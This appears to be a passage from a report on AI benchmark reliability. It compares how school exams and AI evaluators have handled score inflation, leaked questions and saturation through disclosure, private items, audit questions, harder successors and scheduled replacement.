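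According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose on the new version of FrontierMath, but the models ranked in a similar order. As with ImageNet, the ranking had been more reliable than the scores, so the errors mainly misled people who used the benchmark to judge how far AI was from doing research mathematics.

OpenAI was also involved in this work. Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" with OpenAI in 2026 among its collaborations and consultations. There is no sign that this biased the results, and a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, led the new version with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4.

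Epoch AI changed the terms for its next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of questions that mathematicians have not yet answered. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns this benchmark, and anyone can buy access to the programs that check the answers. OpenAI was the only buyer by the launch in July 2026. Access is still unequal if only one company pays, but a contract no longer keeps the others out.

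### Should a developer audit the test that ranks it?

A developer can gain from an audit even if it judges every item honestly. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, take a benchmark of 500 tasks, of which 400 are sound. Each solves 300 of the sound tasks and passes 10 of the 100 faulty ones by luck, but not the same 10. Both score 310, or 62 per cent.

A's developer now inspects every task that A failed, correctly identifies 90 as faulty and removes them. The 10 faulty tasks that remain are the ones A passed, so A scores 310 out of 410, or 75.6 per cent. B loses its lucky passes and scores 300 out of 410, or 73.2 per cent. A now leads by more than 2 percentage points because its developer had no reason to inspect the tasks A passed.

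OpenAI's first coding audit also started from its own model's failures, but OpenAI published no cleaned leaderboard and so gained no such lead. A developer can still benefit from choosing when to audit, because it has more reason to look for faults in a benchmark where it trails than in one where it leads.

The case for letting developers audit benchmarks anyway is mostly practical. They have the strongest models, which can find mistakes that human reviewers miss, and they can afford to pay several engineers to examine each task. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro found faults that the benchmarks' owners had not fixed. If a rule had barred developers from auditing, buyers would probably have relied on those two benchmarks for longer.

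Leaving the work to outsiders doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. Datacurve criticised SWE-Bench Pro while launching a competitor, and many independent evaluators have developers as clients. Who does the work matters less than who makes the final decision and whether others can check it. A developer could pay for the review and flag suspicious items, while the benchmark's owner chooses which items to inspect, using results from several companies' models or a random sample. The owner could then rescore every model and publish the reason for each change, at least for public items. In the example above, inspecting B's failures too would have led to the removal of the 10 tasks that gave A its lead.

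Corrections to private benchmarks are harder to check. Epoch AI published the number of problems it corrected, but it can't publish every correction without giving away the problems. A second organisation could inspect the corrections in confidence, much as NAEP's contractors see secret questions but don't decide how NCES reports the results.

### Proposals for rules and oversight

Most proposals since 2025 rely on benchmark owners to follow them voluntarily. After the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and name its funders from the start. Bean and colleagues gave benchmark authors a checklist that includes defining the ability they want to measure and reporting statistical uncertainty. These are good rules, but the owners most likely to adopt them already care about the problem.

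Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to stop developers from withdrawing scores after testing a model, and to set a public limit on how many variants each could test. LMArena objected that scores for unreleased models don't help people who can't try those models. This objection is reasonable for people choosing a chatbot, but not for readers who want to allow for luck in a developer's best score.

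*Benchmarking is Broken*, a 2025 paper by Zerui Cheng and colleagues, proposes something closer to a school examination, with supervised testing and a secret bank of questions that organisers keep renewing. This would make it much harder to train on the questions, but also harder for outsiders to find errors in them. FutureHouse could check the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public, while errors in FrontierMath, whose questions were mostly private, went largely uncorrected for 19 months.

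Governments have so far preferred guidance to regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for guidelines on how federal agencies should evaluate AI. In early 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, published voluntary draft practices for running and reporting benchmark tests.

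A benchmark regulator like Ofqual could require owners to correct known errors and disclose who has seen the items. But if it also approved particular benchmarks, companies would have even more reason to train their models for them, just as schools had more reason to teach to state tests after No Child Left Behind attached sanctions to the results. A government regulator could also lose its staff quickly, as happened at NCES, a respected agency where cuts removed most of the staff within months.

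An official process might also be too slow. Preparing a round of NAEP can take five years, while Artificial Analysis kept DeepSWE in its coding index for four months. A regulator that had to approve every new benchmark would often finish after developers had moved on to other benchmarks.

Rules about how companies report scores would avoid that delay. The rules could require a developer that advertises a score to state the benchmark's version, the harness, the number of variants it tried and whether it had access to the items. The developer could still choose the benchmark on which it looked best, but buyers would know what to ask when a rival advertised a different one.

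## Rotation and retirement: which practices have worked

A buyer learns little from a company's score if the test questions have leaked or become too easy, even if the buyer knows exactly how the company got the score. The test's owner can then replace the questions, hide them, add a second test or retire the test. Schools and AI evaluators have tried all of these. A practice works well if it limits score inflation, keeps old and new scores comparable, and is something the owner can continue to afford.

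### Publishing old questions and writing new ones

In 1979 New York passed a "truth in testing" law for admission tests such as the SAT. Candidates could ask to see the questions that had counted towards their score, with the official answers and their own. Because testing companies could not safely reuse a published question, they had to write more. Questions that didn't count stayed secret, so the companies could keep using them as anchors and protect the SAT's scale.

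Disclosure helped candidates find mistakes. In 1981, after the College Board had released questions from a preliminary version of the SAT, a 17-year-old in Florida showed that the official answer to a geometry question was wrong. The question described two solids, one with four triangular faces and the other with a square base and four triangular faces, joined at a triangular face. The examiners had counted 4 + 5 − 2 = 7 exposed faces, but two pairs of the remaining triangles line up to form single flat faces, leaving 5. ETS raised about 240,000 scores.

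It is harder to say whether the law limited score inflation. New questions stop candidates from using memorised answers, but not from practising for questions of the same type. New York's later school tests illustrate this risk, because they included near-copies of released questions.

Writing new questions is also expensive, especially for a test that people can take on any day. When ETS introduced a computerised GRE in 1993, it did not release the scored tests, so candidates could not challenge an answer. The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993) reports that ETS hoped to have a disclosure system ready three or four years later. Education Week's *The Test No One Needs* (1995) reports that the computerised exam cost roughly twice as much as the paper one, even with its questions kept secret.

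### Twenty people and a pool of questions

ETS gave the paper GRE four times a year, with different questions each time. It offered the computerised GRE almost every day and drew the questions from a pool. The computerised test was adaptive, so a candidate who answered correctly got a harder question next, and two candidates would not normally see the same set. ETS maintained that this prevented people from memorising questions and passing them on.

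In 1994, Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent 20 employees to take the electronic graduate school exam once each and asked them to remember as many questions as they could. Together they collected 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan showed the results to ETS and said it had not given them to anyone else.

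A group can cover a pool quickly even if nobody in it has an unusual memory. If each of 20 people independently brings back a random 7 per cent of the questions, together they have

1 − 0.93²⁰ = 77 per cent.

If the pool were five times as large, each person would bring back 1.4 per cent of it, and the 20 together would have about 25 per cent. But 100 people would again have about 76 per cent. A larger pool therefore makes theft harder but not impossible. Adaptive tests also do not choose questions at random, and the ones they use most often are the easiest to collect.

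Two ETS test developers had warned of this a year before the launch, according to court documents quoted in FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*. They said that groups might memorise parts of the pool and combine them. ETS nevertheless used a single pool from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second one for the next three months. It had told the New York State Senate that the programme used many pools at once. FairTest campaigns against this kind of testing, but its account here relies on ETS's own papers and sworn testimony.

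ETS suspended the computerised exam for a week and then offered it less often for several months. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reports that ETS promised more question pools and hundreds of additional questions. ETS also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan agreed in 1998 to pay $150,000 and not to copy questions again. The judge found that some questions had reappeared often enough to make cheating possible, but that ETS had since corrected this.

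Kaplan had a commercial interest in the outcome because coaching for a few large paper exams was more profitable than coaching for a daily computerised one. The experiment showed that candidates could inflate their scores, but ETS had no evidence that anyone's results were compromised.

Questions from the GRE later began to appear on websites in Asia. The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reports that ETS spent four years and $12 million redesigning the test, then abandoned the redesign because ETS could not provide enough seats and test centres. Testing companies claimed that they had begun using much larger question pools and changing them more often, but FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* says nobody has proved this. Without proof, outsiders can't tell how much any such changes reduced the problem.

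### England's National Reference Test

In England, exam boards set GCSE grade boundaries partly by predicting, from pupils' results at the end of primary school, how many should reach each grade. This stops a board from gradually becoming more generous, but it may also keep grades from rising when secondary schools improve. England also checks its exam standards with a small secret test given to a sample of pupils.

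The exam regulator, Ofqual, introduced the National Reference Test in 2017 to detect such improvements. Each year, several thousand pupils at around 300 schools take an hour-long test in English or mathematics a few months before their GCSEs. Most of the questions stay the same from year to year, and neither pupils nor schools receive results, so schools have little reason to prepare for the test. Ofqual can consider any change in results when it decides how many pupils should get the higher grades.

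A test this small can detect only fairly large changes. Suppose 6,000 pupils take the mathematics test each year and 70 per cent reach a given standard. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 6,000), or about 0.6 points, and for the difference between two years it is about 0.8. Pupils at the same school tend to get similar results, which might raise the second figure to 1.3. By the usual 95 per cent rule, the pass rate would have to change by about 2.5 points before Ofqual could be confident that pupils' performance had changed.

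After the pandemic, the test revealed a decline in mathematics that GCSE grades obscured. Pupils did worse in 2022 than in 2020, although Ofqual had deliberately set grades more generously than before the pandemic. But there was no test in 2021, so the series has a gap in the middle of the disruption. The test also can only show when grades no longer reflect learning, and does nothing to stop teachers from coaching pupils for the GCSEs themselves.

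### Putting the audit inside the main test

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, proposed mixing audit questions into the high-stakes test. The same pupils would then answer both kinds of question on the same day. They pointed out that NAEP tests only three grades, not every year, and usually on a different scale from the state test. Pupils may also try less hard on NAEP.

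Some audit questions would cover important material that the test usually leaves out, and others would test a familiar topic in an unfamiliar way. For example, a pupil who has memorised 3, 4 and 5 as the sides of a right-angled triangle could fail an audit question whose answer isn't a whole number. Koretz and Béguin hoped audit questions would also give teachers less reason to drill the usual ones. They described five ways to add audit questions to tests that already use anchor items, though only some would put audit questions and the usual ones on one scale.

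In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) tested whether audit questions could detect known score inflation, using three trials in three grades in New York. The state was a good place to try this because its officials had already publicly admitted that its fast-rising mathematics scores were misleading.

In one trial, the researchers put six audit questions into papers the state was using to try out new items. The samples were small, and pupils may not have tried hard. In another, the state let them add up to four audit questions to each form of the real test, which gave them far more pupils but very few audit questions per pupil. The third trial was unplanned: New York had lengthened its tests and begun to cover standards it had previously ignored, so the researchers used the questions on those standards as the audit.

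They could not simply compare scores on the two kinds of question, because audit questions might be harder for everyone. Instead, they checked whether the gap was larger for pupils whose teachers had more reason to coach them. The clearest case was pupils who had scored just below the passing mark the year before. Suppose these pupils get 72 per cent of the ordinary questions right and 55 per cent of the audit questions, while other pupils get 80 and 69. The gaps are 17 and 11 points. The greater difficulty of the audit questions could explain a gap of 11 in both groups, which leaves

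(72 − 55) − (80 − 69) = 6 points

that might come from coaching.

In many of the trials, the gap was larger for pupils just below the passing mark and in poorer schools, as the researchers expected. Several other trials found nothing. Small samples and short sets of audit questions made inflation hard to detect, so these null results are weak evidence against the method. But an official could not yet use the method to say how inflated a particular school's score was.

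The trials also could not show whether audit questions change how teachers prepare pupils. To find out, a state would have to use audit questions for several years and keep writing new ones, since questions become familiar once teachers have seen them. Questions on material outside the state's standards would be especially controversial, because schools could reasonably object that nobody had told them to teach it.

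### Separate tests for rewards and for progress

Neal's 2013 paper proposes the more drastic solution of using one test to reward schools and another to track progress. The tracking test would keep the same format and repeat some questions so that scores stayed comparable. No reward would depend on it, so teachers would have little reason to coach for it. The reward test would change its questions and format each year so that drilling past tests would help little.

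The second test doesn't need a stable scale if rewards depend on rank. Suppose a pupil outscores 60 of 100 pupils who had similar scores the year before. If the new form is 4 points harder for all of them, the pupil still outscores the same 60. Officials could therefore avoid repeated questions, which make equating possible but also make coaching easy. The tracking test would still measure whether pupils as a whole have improved, which ranks can't show.

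NAEP already tracks progress in American states, though not for every grade or year. Most states still use a single test both to judge schools and to report progress, so the full proposal is largely untried. It would require two sets of tests, and pupils might not try hard on one of them. An unpredictable test would also bring more protests from parents and teachers.

### Benchmarks with fresh questions

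AI evaluators can get new questions more cheaply than schools, because people write suitable ones for other purposes. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after its training data was collected. When the benchmark's creators did this, one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems that one website published after the model's release. MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, and its creators found strong signs of contamination in results on AIME 2024, an older competition.

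These benchmarks are good at revealing memorised answers, but their scores are harder to compare over time. A year's AIME papers contain only 30 problems. A model that can solve 80 per cent of such problems has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 7.3 percentage points,

so a small change from one year to the next says little, even if both sets of problems are equally hard.

LiveBench, which covers several subjects, was meant to change more gradually, with about a sixth of its questions replaced each month and all of them within six months. If a model scores 12 points lower on the new questions than on the ones they replaced, its total falls by only 2 points. Its score on the remaining questions also helps show whether the model itself has changed. But those questions have been public for longer, so developers have had more time to train on them.

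Fresh questions are not necessarily harder, so a benchmark can be free of leaked answers and still be useless for choosing between the leading models. Contest organisers write problems for people, who improve much more slowly than AI models, so each new set is soon too easy for the best models. Artificial Analysis removed both LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 from its Intelligence Index in January 2026.

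### Private questions

Owners can also keep the questions private, which prevents them from getting into training data by accident and makes deliberate memorisation harder. A private benchmark is still more exposed than the GRE in one respect. Evaluators usually run a developer's model on the developer's own servers, so the developer could record every question in a single run, whereas Kaplan needed 20 people to collect questions from the GRE. The developer wouldn't get the answers, but it could pay experts to work them out. Owners have to rely on contracts or promises that developers won't record the questions.

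Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise owners not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, close to the overall rate, the 95 per cent range for the true rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7 to 93 per cent, so secrecy could still make a large difference in either direction. They also measured saturation at one point in time, not how fast each benchmark became saturated.

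Even with hundreds of private benchmarks, the comparison would not settle whether secrecy limits score inflation. Models can reach the top of a private test because they have become good at the task, and a public test can have inflated scores while its leading models are still far from the ceiling. To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to compare scores on private and public questions of the same type and difficulty, as Epoch AI did with the solutions it withheld from OpenAI.

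The same study gives better support to other practices. Benchmarks written by experts tended to be less saturated than others of similar age, though age makes that comparison difficult. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger sets of questions and regular updates, including rotating hidden subsets. They also want owners to decide before launch when they will revise or retire a benchmark. This makes it harder for owners to wait until a rival's model takes the lead before declaring the test too easy.

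### Harder successors

An owner can also replace the whole benchmark with a harder one. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, appeared in 2018, and within about a year the best models had passed its estimate of human performance. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks, but by early 2021 models had passed its human estimate too. SuperGLUE did separate the best models again for a while, but because its tasks were different, a gain of 5 points on it did not mean the same as a gain of 5 points on GLUE.

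The ARC-AGI series has followed the same pattern faster. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, in which a model has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. It lasted about five years, until an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024. The second version, with harder puzzles, followed in March 2025. Chollet and colleagues reported that May that the released version of o3 scored only 3 per cent on it. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent on the second version, according to the Mowshowitz post that also gives its ARC-AGI-3 results.

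ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with interactive environments. When it appeared in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, while people could solve every environment. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. Models needed about five years to do well on the first version, 20 months on the second and eight months on the third.

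The series' one source of continuity is that its creators test each version on people. Readers can see that models were once far behind people on a given version and later caught up. But scores on the three versions still aren't on a single scale, because the third also tests exploration and planning over many steps. A model could improve on it without getting better at the original puzzles.

New versions also give developers a new target. Nobody has measured how much of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores came from training on similar puzzles rather than from better general reasoning. Designing a new version and testing it on people takes far more work than adding another year's competition problems.

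### Closing a leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 and ran freely available models on the same benchmarks with the same testing software. In June 2024 it replaced the benchmarks because they had become too easy and some showed signs of contamination or contained errors. In March 2025 it closed the leaderboard after evaluating more than 13,000 models. Its staff said the tests were becoming obsolete and might encourage people to improve models in directions that no longer mattered.

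Closing the leaderboard removed one reason to chase the scores, but developers could still report the same benchmarks elsewhere, and it is not known whether they changed what they trained their models to do. The old results remain comparable within each version of the leaderboard, but nobody can add a new model under the same conditions without recreating the original test setup. Closing it was reasonable for a company that no longer believed in the ranking, though it would be a poor choice for someone who needed to track progress over ten years.

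### Replacing tests on a schedule

Computer makers have dealt with similar problems since the 1980s. SPEC, a consortium that includes many of them, measures a computer's speed by timing it on a set of real programs. One of the ten programs in its first set, released in 1989, spent most of its time multiplying matrices. Companies found ways to reorganise this calculation automatically, which made the program run several times as fast, while the speed of most of the others barely changed.

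SPEC combined the ten results using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the tenth root. If one program runs eight times as fast and the others don't change, the overall score rises by a factor of

8^(1/10) = 1.23,

or 23 per cent. A buyer whose work was not mainly matrix multiplication would have gained much less than that. SPEC dropped the program from its next set in 1992.

SPEC also moved gradually from one set to the next. When it introduced a new set in 2006, companies could still submit results on the old set alone for three months. For the next three months they had to submit results on both, and after that SPEC stopped accepting results on the old set. Buyers could therefore see some computers' results on both sets. SPEC did not offer a formula for converting between them, because the programs had changed and different computers gained or lost by different amounts.

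MLCommons replaces parts of MLPerf in a similar way and publishes new results several times a year. In one group of tests, companies compete to train a given AI model to a set standard in the shortest time. In 2025, MLCommons replaced GPT-3 in these tests with a large version of Llama 3.1, and later replaced BERT, an old language model, with a smaller Llama model. Tests that stay the same can still show how much faster computers have become since the previous round.

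SPEC and MLCommons have an advantage over people who test pupils or AI models, because a speed test has no secret answers. They can publish the task and let rivals inspect one another's results. Their main worry is tuning for the test that doesn't help with other work. They also pay little for comparisons, since the companies that want to advertise the results run the tests themselves. It is hard to say how much score inflation their replacement schedules have prevented, because nobody has compared their tests with similar ones that were never replaced.

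### Ten months of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score, so its owner can replace some of them and keep others. In 2026 the index changed far more often than a school test could. The table shows the main versions.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Tests removed | Private share of the score | Top score at launch |
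|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | Not stated | About 50 |
| 4.1 | 16 June | IFBench | About 20% | 60 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | GPQA Diamond | 40% | Not stated |
| 4.3 | 7 September | τ³-Banking | 45% | 53 |
| 5.0 | 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | 60% | 58 |

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index in January mainly because the best models had become too good for the old tests. VentureBeat reports that top scores fell from 73 on the previous version to 50 or below on version 4.0, although *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 51. Scores fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced tests on which the models did well with tests on which they still failed, such as unpublished problems in physics.

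Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June because it no longer separated the leading models. It also replaced two other tests with harder versions. Artificial Analysis noted that by mid-July the top three models, each from a different company, scored 60, 59 and 57. Six companies had a model above 50, up from two in early June.

An August update changed the AI models that marked some of the answers. Artificial Analysis reported that most scores moved by less than a point. One score rose by 2.7 points, almost as much as the gap between first and third place in July.

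The index then changed twice in four days. When Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September because models had saturated it, the company said it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major model launches. This policy was sensible because buyers could compare the summer's new models on nearly the same tests, but it also kept a test in use that the company was already planning to replace. The company stopped waiting because the best models were improving so fast.

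The September changes show that a score means little without its version number. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and 51 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis. Anyone comparing only the scores would have thought the model had become much worse in a month.

No single adjustment can convert scores from one version to another. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5.0, while GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights, fell from 44 to 32. Adding 4 points to every old score would be right for Astra but would put GLM-5.3 16 points too high. The same problem prevents equating when two tests measure different things, and it would remain even if Artificial Analysis ran every old model on the new version.

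Artificial Analysis reports that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points on version 4.3 of its index to 12 on version 5.0. This may be because the new tests require abilities that open-weight models lack, rather than because private questions exposed inflated scores on the old public tests. The gap was widest on a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam and a new test of scientific work, neither of which counts towards the index's private share. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro also led all others on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has public tasks.

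One of the private tests also shows how an owner can make a benchmark harder without writing new questions. CritPt, the physics benchmark, had 70 questions in its second version. Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, which left 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72 per cent on these. If it would also have solved the other 30, its score on all 70 questions would be

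(0.72 × 40 + 30) / 70 = 84 per cent.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61 per cent on the 40 questions, so Astra led by 11 points. On the full set, the same answers would have given Astra a lead of about 6 points. Removing questions that everyone solves makes the gap look larger but adds no evidence about which model is better.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5.0 to track models over time on one continuous scale. This resembles Neal's proposal, since one index can now change often while the other preserves the trend. But developers can advertise either score, whereas Neal wanted nobody to gain from a better result on the tracking test. The Progress Index will need statistical links like those Epoch AI uses, and any old inflation in those links could carry over.

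Frequent changes are expensive too. Running Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting on version 5.0 costs an average of $10.04 per task, while the best model available in June cost $1.78 per task on version 4.1. The models and the method of averaging differ, so harder tests explain only part of the increase. New tests are also hard to design. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know far more about raising scores than about creating meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

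### The practices compared

| Practice | Did it limit inflation? | Did it keep scores comparable? | What did it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing and replacing questions, as in New York | Evidence missing for the SAT; similar new questions still allowed drilling in schools | Yes, with secret anchor items | New questions for every form |
| Larger question pools, as for the GRE | Made memorising harder; evidence missing on scores | Evidence missing | Hundreds of extra questions |
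| A small secret test, as in England | No, but it can reveal inflation | Yes, apart from a gap in 2021 | An hour for each sampled pupil; total evidence missing |
| Audit questions inside the main test | Detected signs of it in many trials but not all; effect on teaching untested | Possible in some designs; evidence missing | A steady supply of unfamiliar questions |
| Separate tests for rewards and progress | Full proposal largely untried | Yes in principle; evidence missing | Two sets of tests |
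| Continually renewed benchmarks | Reduced the value of memorised answers, but not of practice on similar tasks | Only partly | Cheap questions, but repeated testing |
| Private benchmark items | Make memorising harder; evidence missing on the size of the effect | Yes, while the items and harness stay the same | Secure testing, and errors that outsiders can't easily find |
| Harder successors, such as ARC-AGI-3 | Evidence missing | No | A new benchmark each time |
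| Closing a leaderboard | Removed one target; evidence missing on training | Only among the old results | Little for the owner, but the series ends |
| Scheduled replacement, as by SPEC and MLPerf | Removed a program that companies had exploited; wider evidence missing | Partly, through overlapping results or unchanged tests | Companies run both sets for a while |
| Frequent revision of a combined index | Evidence missing | Only within a version; the new Progress Index is untested | Repeated runs of many models on expensive tasks |
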